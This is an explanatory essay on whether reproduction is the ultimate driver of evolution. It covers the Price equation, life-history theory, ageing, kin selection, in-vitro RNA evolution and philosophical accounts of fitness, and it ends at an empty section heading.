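# Is reproduction the ultimate driver of evolution, and what would replace it in digital systems?

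## What does it mean to say that reproduction drives evolution?

In biology, evolution is change over generations in the make-up of a population. Natural selection is the part of that change that happens because some variants do better than others as a result of their traits. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin argued for it at length the next year in *On the Origin of Species*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with long legs run faster, so they catch more prey, starve less often and leave more pups. Their pups tend to have long legs too and also leave more pups than short-legged wolves do, so long legs spread over the generations. Darwin thought that selection could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye by preserving small improvements over enough generations.

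Because every round of selection ends in offspring, people may call reproduction the "ultimate driver" of evolution or say that living things exist to reproduce. They may mean that biologists measure selection by counting offspring, that differences in reproduction produce adaptations, or that organisms, or perhaps evolution itself, have reproduction as a goal. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others, but showing why takes a few definitions and a little algebra.

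### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to what he called its "logical skeleton":

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity, or in Lewontin's words, "fitness is heritable").

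Lewontin argued that the population will evolve while these conditions hold. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural instead of genetic. He also didn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Darwin, by contrast, came to the struggle for existence through Thomas Malthus's essay on overpopulation.

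Lewontin's simplest example contains no organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0; without the chemical, both doubled every minute. So the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. Molecules that form by ordinary reactions, with no earlier molecule as a template, have neither reproduction nor heredity, and Lewontin held that they cannot undergo natural selection. Some philosophers now want to drop the requirement of reproduction, including Papale (2020) in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*.

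The third condition had to be revised. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines a population in which tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, but in the next generation height does not affect how many offspring an individual has. Fitness is not heritable in this population, yet average height has increased. Lewontin's later versions of the condition require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait itself.

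### Fitness, heredity, lineages and replicators

Fitness is how well a variant does under selection, and biologists usually measure it by how many offspring the variant is expected to contribute. The word "expected" matters because if fitness were the number of offspring an organism happens to leave, "the fitter leave more offspring" would be true by definition. The propensity account of fitness is one attempt to avoid this problem.

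Counting offspring also requires choosing whether to count per lifetime or per unit of time. Godfrey-Smith describes two types, A and B, in which every individual eventually splits into two, so all individuals have the same number of offspring. Suppose A splits once a day and B once every two days. The A population then multiplies by 2 each day and the B population by the square root of 2, about 1.41, so A takes over only because it increases faster. Where generations overlap, as in humans and most other organisms, biologists have to count offspring per unit of time or assume for convenience that everyone reproduces at the same time.

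Reproduction is the making of new individuals by a parent that plays a special causal role in what they are like. Heredity is the likeness between parents and offspring that parents have passed on, and it comes in degrees. One measure is the slope of the line that best predicts an offspring's trait from its parent's. For height, a slope of 1 means that the children of tall parents are, on average, as far above the mean as their parents are, and a slope of 0 means that they are no taller than other children.

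In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the philosopher Robert Brandon held that lineages, or lines of descent from parent to offspring, are what evolve. Stars also change, but they do not reproduce, so Brandon concluded that biological theory does not apply to them.

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in 1976 for anything whose structure gets copied. Genes are the standard example, but Dawkins wanted a broader word, and it fits a self-copying computer program well. In a herd where faster deer escape predators and leave more fawns, the genes that make deer faster are replicators, and the deer are what Dawkins called their vehicles. A deer reproduces, but its fawn mixes the genes of two parents and is a copy of neither. For this reason, Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can work without replicators, as long as parents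 and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations.

### A ten per cent advantage

Take a large asexual population in which one individual in a hundred carries a new variant. For every 10 offspring that an ordinary individual leaves, a carrier leaves 11. Offspring always match their parent, and the advantage never changes. If p is the variant's share of the population and q the share of everyone else, the shares in the next generation stand in the ratio 1.1p to q. The odds, p/q, therefore grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation:

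odds after t generations = (1/99) × 1.1^t

Going from a 1% share to a 99% share means going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1, an increase by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. If the odds grow by a factor of 1.1 per generation, this takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1, or about 96 generations. That is about two days for bacteria that divide every half-hour and well over two thousand years for humans.

The variant's share grows slowly at first, from 1% to about 1.1% in the first generation. By generation 48 it has reached roughly half the population, and a single generation then raises it from 50% to 52.4%. Growth slows after that because fewer rivals remain to displace. In a small population, luck could easily wipe out the variant at the start, whatever its advantage.

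Some advantages in nature are far larger. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which pollen carrying one version of a gene has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposed it, this advantage would cut the weaker version to about a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations. He inferred that biologists should rarely see such competition in progress unless selection on whole plants, or at some higher level, opposes it.

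### The Price equation

George Price, who came to evolutionary theory from chemistry and science journalism, published an equation in the early 1970s that does this bookkeeping for any measurable trait. Let z be an individual's value for the trait (its height, say) and w its number of offspring, and let Z and W be the averages of these over all the parents. Write Δz for the difference between an individual and the average of its own offspring, and ΔZ for the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Then

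W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side is the change in the average trait, multiplied by average fitness. The first term on the right, the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with high values of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no overall tendency. The second term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, with more weight given to parents who have more offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls it transmission. It covers mutation, biased inheritance and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that it includes every force outside the selection term, even lightning strikes and new sources of food.

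The ten per cent variant fits into the equation if carriers have z = 1 and everyone else has z = 0, so that Z is the variant's share. When half the population carries the variant, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.05 gives 0.0238, the same 2.4 percentage points as before. The transmission term is zero because offspring match their parents.

If 5% of the carriers' offspring revert to the ordinary type, the selection term is 0.1pq and the transmission term is −0.055p. The two cancel when q is 0.55, so the variant stops spreading at 45% of the population. If 10% revert, the variant declines until it disappears, even though its carriers always leave more offspring than everyone else, because too few of those offspring are carriers themselves.

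Godfrey-Smith gives a neater case, in which all three of Lewontin's conditions hold but average height doesn't change. Three individuals have height 1 and three have height 2. Five of the six leave one offspring each, of their own height. The sixth, who is tall, leaves four tall offspring and three short ones. Taller parents have more offspring on average, and their offspring are taller on average, but the average height is 1.5 in both generations. The transmission term of −0.5 cancels the selection term of +0.5.

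If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative, so without mutation average fitness cannot fall. This is a version of R. A. Fisher's 1930 "fundamental theorem". Harris (2026) derives it from the Price equation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* and notes that mutation removes the guarantee.

Researchers disagree about how much the equation explains. It is an identity, which means that it follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any population. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. In his view, the equation defines selection, and predictions require further assumptions about a particular case. That seems right, but it limits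 how far the equation can support the claim that reproduction is the "ultimate driver" of evolution. Offspring appear in the selection term because w was defined in terms of them from the start, so their appearance there is not a finding about evolution.

Price thought w could measure something other than offspring. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), an essay written about 1971 and published after his death, gives the example of a row of flasks holding solutions of different strengths. Someone pours a little from each flask into its own beaker. If the stronger solutions contribute more, the average strength is higher in the beakers than it was in the flasks. Price counted this as selection, although nothing reproduces. His definition needs only two sets and a rule that matches the members of one to the members of the other; in evolutionary biology the rule is usually parentage.

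### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that reproduction is the ultimate driver of evolution can mean that selection is measured by counting offspring. Brandon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as the mainstream position, in which survival matters only as far as it contributes to reproduction. Supporting the claim requires showing that offspring numbers or rates of increase predict better than other measures, such as years survived, which variants will spread. The two types that split at different speeds show how a plausible count can fail.

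A stronger claim is that differences in reproduction cause adaptation, the fit between organisms and their surroundings. Counting offspring is not enough to establish this, as two of Brandon's examples show. In a dense patch of annual plants, one genotype grows faster from germination, shades its neighbours and sets more seed. In a second patch, two genotypes grow identically under the same conditions, but one sets less seed because more of its seeds landed by chance on soil full of lead. The seed counts look much the same in both patches, but the plants' own traits explain them only in the first, and Brandon counts only that case as natural selection. Biologists tell such cases apart by growing the genotypes side by side in a common garden. They also have to watch for hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads because it happens to occur with another trait that increases reproduction.

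"Adaptation" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a trait that selection made more common or one that selection built up over many steps. Elisabeth Lloyd's *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) illustrates the difference with the peppered moth and Darwin's finches. Dark moths already existed before they became common in polluted woods, so selection changed only the proportions. The finches' beaks went beyond anything in the ancestral population, through many rounds of selection on a changing population. Evidence that selection sorts existing variants is plentiful and fairly easy to get. Showing that selection built a beak or an eye requires evidence of a history of accumulated steps.

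The remaining claim is that reproduction motivates organisms, or evolution itself. The field's vocabulary can suggest this. Lewontin opens his article by calling natural selection the "motive force" of evolution, though he meant a cause, in the engineering sense. Dawkins defined a vehicle as something that can be regarded as a machine "programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride ...". Price, by contrast, wanted a physical rather than psychological definition of selection, one that left out preference and decision.

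Seed counts and common-garden experiments provide no evidence about motives. Spiegelman's RNA varied, copied itself at different rates with the enzyme's help and passed on its differences, although nothing in the tube could want anything. Evidence of a motive would have to come from an organism's behaviour, meaning what it detects and pursues, and what it gives up when, for example, it has to choose between eating and mating.

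## Why does reproduction count for more than survival?

A variant can keep its place in a population by surviving or by leaving offspring, and comparing the two requires a common scale. Ecologists use the yearly growth factor, the number by which a type multiplies from one year to the next:

growth factor = P + cB

Here P is the share of adults that survive the year, B is the number of young per adult, and c is the share of young that live to breed the following year. If 60% of adults survive and each has 10 young, of which one in twenty lives to breed, the factor is 0.6 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.1, so the type grows by 10% a year. Biologists credit the formula to Charnov and Schaffer (1973), whose *Life history consequences of natural selection* used it to settle a puzzle about plants.

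A surviving adult adds as much to the total as a surviving young one. But P, the fraction of adults that survive, cannot exceed 1, while cB, the number of surviving young per adult, can be 2, 10 or 100. A type that never breeds has a growth factor of P, so even if its members are immortal, its numbers can only hold steady.

Suppose immortal non-breeders share a habitat with an equal number of breeders. Half of the adult breeders die every year, but breeders leave an average of 0.51 surviving young each per year, so their population is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.51 = 1.01 annually. After 100 years the breeders outnumber the immortals by only 2.7 to 1. After 1,000 years the ratio is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000 to 1, although the original breeders died long ago. The breeders gain ground only if they more than replace their dead. If they left 0.49 surviving young each, their population would shrink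 by 1% a year, and after 1,000 years the immortals would outnumber them by about 23,000 to 1.

### Cole's paradox

In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole compared annual plants, which set seed once and die, with perennials, which set seed year after year. *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020), a spreadsheet exercise for students, reproduces the comparison. If each annual leaves 11 offspring, the population multiplies by 11 each year. If each perennial leaves 10 offspring a year and never dies, its population also multiplies by 11, because the parent survives alongside the 10 offspring. One extra offspring a year therefore adds as much to population growth as never dying, which makes it hard to explain why perennials exist.

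The comparison assumes that every seed survives. If only a share c of seeds survive, and adults have a chance P of surviving the year, the annual has to produce P/c more seeds than the perennial to keep up. In an example from the course notes *Life history strategies*, adults have an 80% chance of surviving the year and seeds have a one in a thousand chance, so the annual needs 800 extra seeds. Charnov and Schaffer resolved the paradox by explaining that repeated breeding has the advantage when adults survive more reliably than young (Hughes, 2017, *Between semelparity and iteroparity*).

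Unpredictable years make survival even more valuable, because growth factors multiply from one year to the next. Suppose good and bad years alternate, and young survive four times as well in the good ones. An annual might have growth factors of 1.8 and 0.45, and a perennial with 80% adult survival might have 1.2 and 0.9. The annual has the higher average, 1.125 against 1.05, but over two years it shrinks by 19% while the perennial grows by 8%. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero-Gómez, 2026) describes this kind of adult survival as bet-hedging, because adults that live through a year in which all the young die can breed again.

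### Trading survival for offspring

An animal or plant can't use the energy it puts into breeding for growth, repair or defence. In the model in *Life History Trade-Offs*, births rise in proportion to breeding effort, and survival falls as effort increases. Suppose adults that don't breed have a 90% chance of surviving the year, while adults that put everything into breeding leave an average of 0.9 surviving young and die. Either type shrinks by 10% a year. If the loss of survival is proportional to the square of effort, adults that make half the maximum effort leave an average of 0.45 surviving young and have a 67.5% chance of surviving themselves, so their type grows by 12.5% a year.

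Now suppose that full effort yields two surviving young instead of 0.9. Breeding once and dying then gives the highest growth factor, 2. Selection should therefore favour a shorter life wherever it leads to enough extra offspring, and in some species it has favoured breeding only once. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez estimate that around 5,000 of the one million named animal species, or 0.5%, breed this way.

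Males of the genus *Antechinus*, small insect-eating marsupials in Australia, are an extreme case. At about 11 months old, they mate over a few days, for 12 to 14 hours at a time, and all die within two or three weeks. Rising testosterone at maturity sets off a surge of stress hormones that breaks down their tissues and shuts down their immune systems. Males die regardless of how often they have mated, and only castrated males survive. Females share the males' nests and can live for two years and breed twice, so predators or a harsh habitat can't easily explain why the males die. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez attribute the deaths to competition between males to fertilise the same females.

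In Pacific salmon, the environment matters more. Fish that swim far upriver to spawn are unlikely to survive to make the journey again, so they lose little by putting everything into the first attempt. Salmon and trout species that breed once use more than 70% of their energy reserves to spawn, while their relatives that breed repeatedly use less than 60%. Breeding only once is rare, which also fits the growth factor, because when adults are much more likely to survive than their young, selection usually favors keeping the adults alive to breed again.

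Reproduction shortens life less in animals that breed repeatedly. Garratt, Lagisz and colleagues (2025), in *Sterilization and contraception increase lifespan across vertebrates*, found that blocking reproduction raised life expectancy by an average of 10–20%. Their evidence included zoo records from 117 mammal species. Zoos don't choose at random which animals to sterilise, so these records are weaker evidence than an experiment. The cause differs between the sexes. In the Max Planck Society's *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals*, Garratt says that castration, but not vasectomy, lengthens males' lives. This suggests that testosterone shortens males' lives through its effects on the body and behaviour. Several methods lengthen females' lives, which is consistent with bearing and rearing young shortening them.

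### Why bodies wear out

Ageing is harder to explain than death in the act of breeding, because an animal that stayed in good repair could go on having young. Peter Medawar, in 1952, and George Williams, in 1957, argued that selection weakens with age because fewer individuals are still alive for it to act on.

Natural selection against a fatal mutation weakens quickly as the age at which it kills increases. For example, an animal that never ages might breed once a year, always have the same number of young, and have an 80% chance of surviving from one breeding season to the next. A mutation that kills its carriers before their first season prevents them from having any offspring. One that kills them after the tenth season reduces their expected offspring by only 0.8^10, or 11%, because most carriers would have died of something else by then. If it kills them after the twentieth season, the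 reduction is 1.2%.

Medawar argued that harmful mutations with such late effects can accumulate because selection hardly removes them. Williams added that selection can favour some of them. In the example, a gene that increased the number of young by 2% every year and killed its carriers after the twentieth season would spread, because carriers would have on average 1.02 × 0.988, or about 1.008, times as many young over their lives as non-carriers.

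William Hamilton generalised the argument. As Roper, Green and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population*, selection against death is at full strength until the age of first reproduction, then declines to zero at the age of last reproduction. Survival beyond that age leaves no further offspring, so in Hamilton's model it has no value. *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging* describes the decline of selection with age as "unchallenged" for age-structured populations.

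If this is right, moving reproduction to later ages should lengthen life. *Evolution, Chance, and Aging* describes experiments that bred fruit flies at later and later ages, so that flies that died young left no offspring. Michael Rose, who ran some of the best-known of these experiments, obtained flies that lived more than twice as long as their ancestors. Williams's version of the theory also predicts that such flies will lay fewer eggs, at least early in life. Rose's long-lived flies laid more, though he suspects that something in the laboratory conditions was responsible. *Horizons in the evolution of aging* cites many other experiments, mostly on fruit flies, in which longer life did come with lower fertility.

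There is less support for a related prediction, that animals should age faster if predators kill most of them young, because selection for a durable body is weaker. To test this, David Reznick and colleagues raised guppies in the laboratory from Trinidadian rivers with and without a dangerous predator. According to *Genetic and Pharmacological Factors That Influence Reproductive Aging in Nematodes*, the guppies from the dangerous rivers bred earlier and had more young, as expected, but they also lived longer. Later models can explain this. Deaths that fall equally on all ages leave fewer old animals, but they also slow the population's growth, which makes late births count for more relative to early ones, and the two effects can cancel out. *Timing of mortality during development alters the evolution of aging* notes that the prediction holds only if deaths depend on age or crowding acts in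 particular ways.

Most biologists think ageing is a by-product of evolution, but a minority think selection may favour ageing itself. *A scenario for an evolutionary selection of ageing* explores this possibility. On either view, selection does not preserve bodies for their own sake, even where old bodies could perhaps be repaired.

### Workers that never breed

Some animals survive, work and die without ever reproducing. Workers of some ant species have no functioning ovaries, and Darwin at first feared that sterile insects would be fatal to the whole theory. Hamilton's solution, published in 1964, was that a gene can spread by causing its carriers to help relatives who are likely to carry copies of it. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

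relatedness × benefit > cost

The cost is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and the benefit is the number of extra offspring the relative has. For a rare gene, relatedness is roughly the chance that the relative inherited a copy from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Selection therefore favors giving up two offspring to help a full sister only if she has more than four extra offspring as a result.

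A worker ant helps her mother, the queen, produce more siblings. If the queen has mated with only one male, each sibling has on average a 1/2 chance of carrying any given gene of the worker's, the same as the worker's own child. (Male ants hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker's relatedness is 3/4 to her sisters and 1/4 to her brothers, but this averages 1/2 if the queen raises equal numbers of each.) Suppose that a worker could either leave and raise two young by herself, or stay and enable the queen to raise three more. Leaving would produce on average 2 × 1/2 = 1 copy of the gene, and staying would produce 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If the queen has mated with so many males that nearly all the new siblings are half-siblings, staying would produce only about 0.75 copies, fewer than if the worker left.

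The gene also has to act in only some of its carriers, because a gene that sterilised every carrier would vanish in a generation. If it acts only in larvae fed a worker's diet, siblings that become queens or males can pass it on.

Inclusive fitness accounts for this by adding together an individual's effect on its own reproduction and its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. It also changes the explanation of ageing. Hamilton's argument that the force of selection declines with age assumes that individuals do not affect one another, but Roper and colleagues point out that this is not true of social animals. A grandmother who can no longer have children may still increase the number of her grandchildren, and selection can then favour her survival.

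Sterile workers show that an organism's own offspring can't be all that matters. They have none, yet the genes that make them work can still spread if the total number of copies increases, whichever bodies carry them. The case for reproduction therefore has to be about replicators that get copied rather than organisms that reproduce.

### RNA in a test tube

Genes normally get copied only if they help to build something that survives long enough to breed. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) removed that requirement in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, using the same RNA system that Lewontin gave as an example. They started with RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature, this RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. The researchers supplied the enzyme, so the RNA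 needed only the features that let the enzyme recognise and copy it.

They let copying run for 20 minutes, moved a small sample into a fresh tube of enzyme and building blocks, and repeated this through 74 transfers. They cut the copying time in stages to 5 minutes, to favour the molecules that finished first. Each sample was 0.02 ml from a 0.25 ml tube, so each molecule had only an 8% chance of reaching the next tube. Without copying, only about three in a million of the original molecules would have been left after five transfers, however stable they were.

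After the fourth transfer the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length. The enzyme was making RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight. Because each molecule was only 17% of the original size, it was making about 15 times as many new molecules in the same time (2.6/0.17). Mills and colleagues inferred that the RNA had also come to work better with the enzyme, because shortening alone would not explain the increase.

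The 1967 results suggest that the RNA shrank to about 500 to 700 nucleotides, the units of RNA. The molecular weight that Mills and colleagues measured suggests about 500, while 17 per cent of 4,217, the starting length given in the scholarly review *Viruses and Evolution*, is about 700. The review gives the final length as 218, and popular accounts often say that the RNA shrank from about 4,500 nucleotides to 218. That final length is not in the 1967 paper. It comes from *A Replicating RNA Molecule Suitable for a Detailed Analysis of Extracellular Evolution* (1972), by Kacian, Mills and colleagues, who wanted a molecule short enough to sequence. *Nucleotide sequence of microvariant RNA* (1975) describes an RNA of about that length as a product of the enzyme reaction itself, so it was probably not a descendant of the virus RNA in the 74 transfers.

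The experiment is the clearest demonstration that selection for copying can remove everything else, including the ability to live outside the tube. It is a weaker guide to how much survival matters in general, because the researchers discarded at least 92% of the molecules at each step, which made survival almost worthless.

### When there is no room to grow

The breeders that grew by 1% a year for 1,000 years would need 21,000 times as much room as they started with. In a full environment, births can only balance deaths, so the average growth factor is 1.

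In a growing population, early births have an extra advantage because the young can start breeding sooner. *Life history strategies* describes Lewontin's data on two populations of fruit flies, one from Brisbane and one from Rabaul in Papua New Guinea. The Brisbane flies survive longer and leave more than four times as many offspring over a lifetime, yet both populations grow at the same rate because the Rabaul flies breed earlier. If crowding reduced the survival of both kinds of young equally until growth stopped, breeding earlier would no longer make up for having fewer offspring, and the Brisbane flies would outcompete the Rabaul flies. Charnov (2009) estimates that reproductive effort should be 1 + rE times as large in a growing population as in a stable one, where r is the growth rate and E is the average adult lifespan. For a population that grows by 2% a year, with an average adult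 lifespan of 10 years, effort should be 20% higher.

Survival can even count for as much as reproduction. Suppose a hillside has room for 1,000 plants, with 500 places held by immortal plants that never set seed and the rest by ordinary plants. Half of the ordinary plants die each year, and seedlings from the ordinary plants fill the 250 open places. The growth factor, which adds survivors and new seedlings per plant, is 1 + 0 for the immortal plants and 0.5 + 0.5 for the ordinary ones. Each type keeps its 500 places whether the ordinary plants produce ten seeds each or ten thousand. Producing more seeds helps an ordinary plant compete with other ordinary plants for the 250 openings, but it can't displace an immortal plant.

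Non-breeders can tie with breeders only if they almost never die. With even a 1% chance of dying each year, they would lose half their places to seedlings within 69 years and could never regain them. Clonal organisms that live for very long periods and hardly breed come closest to meeting this condition.

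## Is fitness a cause of evolution or a record of it?

Growth factors and Hamilton's rule predict which types will spread, but biologists calculate them from counts of survivors and offspring. Critics of Darwin have long suspected that this makes his theory circular. In 1864 the philosopher Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest. If "the fittest" means the organisms that leave the most offspring, saying that they leave the most is true by definition and explains nothing. Biologists have sometimes defined the word this way, as C. H. Waddington did in a 1968 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes. The philosopher Karl Popper at first dismissed the theory as unfalsifiable, and later called it respectable but still untestable.

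The usual first answer is that the theory also depends on facts. The claim that a heritable advantage in leaving offspring will spread is close to a mathematical truth, but biologists have to find out whether any organisms have such advantages. Matthen and Ariew point out in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* (2002) that even the existence of these advantages is not enough to explain evolution. Darwin thought that offspring blend their parents' traits, but Fisher showed that blending would use up the differences in a population too quickly to sustain large changes, unless mutation were implausibly frequent. So the theory makes claims that could have been false, including claims about inheritance. It still needs a meaning for "fitness" other than the number of offspring an organism happens to leave.

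### A disposition to leave offspring

Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) proposed that fitness is a propensity, meaning a disposition that produces its effects with a certain probability. Fragility is also a disposition. A fragile glass may never break, but if someone drops it and it shatters, its fragility helps explain why. Similarly, an organism disposed to leave many offspring may leave none. Matthen and Ariew imagine two similar animals, one with better eyesight. Lightning kills the sharp-eyed one, and the other survives. If fitness were the number of offspring left, the survivor could easily count as fitter. On the propensity interpretation, the sharp-eyed animal was fitter but unlucky.

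"The fitter animal leaves more offspring" is no longer true by definition, because it can now be false in a particular case. But it still follows closely from the definition that the fitter animal will *probably* leave more, and the disposition explains little by itself. Most of the explanation has to come from what the disposition depends on, such as the molecular structure of the glass, or the animal's eyes and the cliffs it might fall from.

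Philosophers also disagree about where the probabilities come from. Brandon and Scott Carson traced some of them to quantum events, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no independent evidence that quantum chance matters to most differences in fitness. *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness and the Propensity Interpretation of Probability* treats this dispute as neither supporting nor undermining the propensity view of fitness. Suárez (2022), in *The Complex Nexus of Evolutionary Fitness*, argues that philosophers in the debate have confused propensities, probabilities and frequencies. For the sharp-eyed animal, these would be its disposition to survive, its chance of surviving, and the share of similar animals that survive.

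Biologists need a number to compare organisms, and Brandon used the expected number of offspring, the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities. An organism with a 50% chance of leaving no offspring, a 30% chance of leaving two and a 20% chance of leaving five has a fitness of 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.6.

### Why expected offspring is not enough

Suppose that two lines each start with one organism and that parents die after breeding. In the steady line, every individual has 2 offspring. In the variable line, every individual has 1 offspring in odd-numbered generations and 3 in even-numbered ones, so both lines average 2. After ten generations, the steady line has 2^10 = 1,024 members and the variable line has 3^5 = 243. (The encyclopedia entry, which takes the example from Brandon, gives 512 for the steady line, but that is its size after nine generations.) As with the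 perennial in unpredictable years, the steady line grows larger because growth factors multiply, and 2 × 2 is more than 1 × 3.

The expected number of offspring also leaves out when offspring are born and what happens to them. It cannot distinguish a type that splits every day from one that splits every two days. Nor can it detect the "grandchildless" mutation in some fruit flies, which makes all their offspring sterile without changing how many they have. Counting grandchildren instead would account for this mutation, but some mutations in other species cause sterility only dozens of generations later. Weighting each offspring by its fertility and chances of survival does not help either, because the weights would themselves be measures of fitness.

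Brandon responded by subtracting a correction for variance, whose form biologists would have to work out case by case. Variance usually lowers fitness but can sometimes raise it when average fitness is low, and lopsided distributions need a further correction. The encyclopedia entry argues that the list of corrections is endless, because each strategy for leaving offspring can prompt a counter-strategy in competitors. A definition with so many gaps cannot show what all cases of selection have in common.

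### A long-run definition

Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, reply that these examples refute only one way of turning the propensity into a number. They propose another:

F = exp [ lim (t → ∞) (1/t) × Σ Pr(ω) ln φ(ω, t) ]

Here ω is one possible future line of descent from the organism, Pr(ω) is its probability, and φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants alive at time t if that future comes about. To find F, take the logarithm of the number of descendants in each possible future, average the logarithms using the probabilities as weights, and divide by the time elapsed. Then let the time grow without limit and undo the logarithm. (Pence and Ramsey write an integral instead of a sum, because there are infinitely many possible futures.)

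F is a long-run growth factor. The steady line has 2^t members after t generations. The logarithm of that is t × ln 2, and dividing by t and undoing the logarithm gives F = 2. The variable line triples every two generations, so its F is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. In general, t is measured in time rather than generations, so breeding earlier raises F, other things being equal. A mutation that causes sterility many generations later lowers F because the formula has no cut-off date.

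Pence and Ramsey also compare an organism that is certain to have one offspring with one that has an even chance of having none or two. Each organism's descendants have the same chances as it does. Both organisms have one offspring on average, but Pence and Ramsey judge the first to be fitter because its line continues forever, while the second's will almost certainly die out. After ten generations, the second line has an 86% chance of being extinct. The average number of descendants in that generation is still one, because the few lines that survive have about seven members each.

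The conclusion is convincing for a single organism and less so for a type with many members. A thousand gamblers whose luck is independent would probably have between 800 and 1,200 descendants in total after ten generations. But large numbers give no protection against bad years that strike the whole type at once.

The formula also has trouble with extinction. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of extinction makes the average minus infinity and F zero. This is the intended result for the gambler, but an organism with a 1% chance of dying childless and a 99% chance of leaving three offspring would also score zero, as would nearly every real organism. Pence and Ramsey avoid this by assuming that a line always has some chance of surviving. They admit that the assumption is unrealistic, and suggest counting a population as extinct once it falls below some small size. But if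 extinct lines had a small fixed size in the formula instead of zero, the gambler would score exactly 1, the same as its rival. The definition seems better suited to large populations in changeable environments, which biologists developed the mathematics to study. Joel Cohen and Christopher Heyde, for example, used an equivalent measure to estimate the average growth rate of striped bass in the Potomac River.

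The formula also assumes that growth does not depend on how many organisms are already present, so it does not cover crowded populations, such as a full hillside where seedlings can grow only when a space opens. It does not cover populations whose numbers fluctuate chaotically either. Pence and Ramsey point to more complex models that handle both cases.

Brandon had objected to earlier long-run definitions of fitness on the grounds that selection happens one generation at a time, so it could not respond to what will happen many generations later. Pence and Ramsey compare fitness with the half-life of uranium. Physicists define the half-life by how much uranium will remain after a very long time, although later events do not affect how the atoms decay now. This comparison is a good defence of the formula as a description, but it does not show that a quantity defined over infinite time can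 cause a change in a population this year.

### Fitness as a running total

Matthen and Ariew think biologists use "fitness" to mean two things. One is an organism's overall competitive advantage from its heritable traits, which is what most people have in mind when they say that long legs make a wolf fitter. The other, which they call predictive fitness, is the rate at which a gene or trait is expected to increase, and it is the number used in the equations of population genetics. They argue that predictive fitness does not cause evolution, just as the expected return on an investment does not cause the investment to grow. The growth comes from profits and dividends, and the expected return is an estimate of it.

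Matthen and Ariew illustrate selection with a $200 account, half in a fund that grows by 6% a year and half in one that grows by 2%. At first the whole account grows by 4% a year. After 40 years the faster fund makes up about 82% of the money, and the account grows by about 5.3% a year. The faster fund's share has increased much as a fitter variant's share of a population does. This happened because the two funds grew at different rates, each for its own reasons, and no extra force called selection acted on the money. They hold that natural selection in a population is likewise the sum of many births and deaths.

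Matthen and Ariew are arguing against the philosopher Elliott Sober, who in 1984 compared evolution to Newton's mechanics. He treated selection, mutation, migration and drift (change through chance) as forces that act on a population as gravity and friction act on a moving body. They reply that in four tosses of a fair coin, two heads are six times as likely as four, but the same coin and the same way of tossing explain both results, so four heads don't require a second force. Similarly, the fitter of two variants might take over one population and die out in another just like it, with no difference in the causes at work.

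Forces also need a common unit. A physicist can add the pull of gravity on an oil drop to the electric force on it. But if a species cares for its young, resists malaria, and is weak but quick, biologists have no general way to add up the effects of these traits on fitness, so they have to estimate total fitness from offspring counts.

Matthen and Ariew prefer to compare selection to the heating of a pot of water. Heat moves from the stove into the water through countless collisions between molecules, some of which carry energy the other way. The overall trend is real, and statistics explains it, but it is not a separate process from the collisions. Denis Walsh and Tim Lewens are also "statisticalists". Walsh holds that the distribution of fitness in a population explains how the population changes but does not cause the change.

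### Selection as a cause

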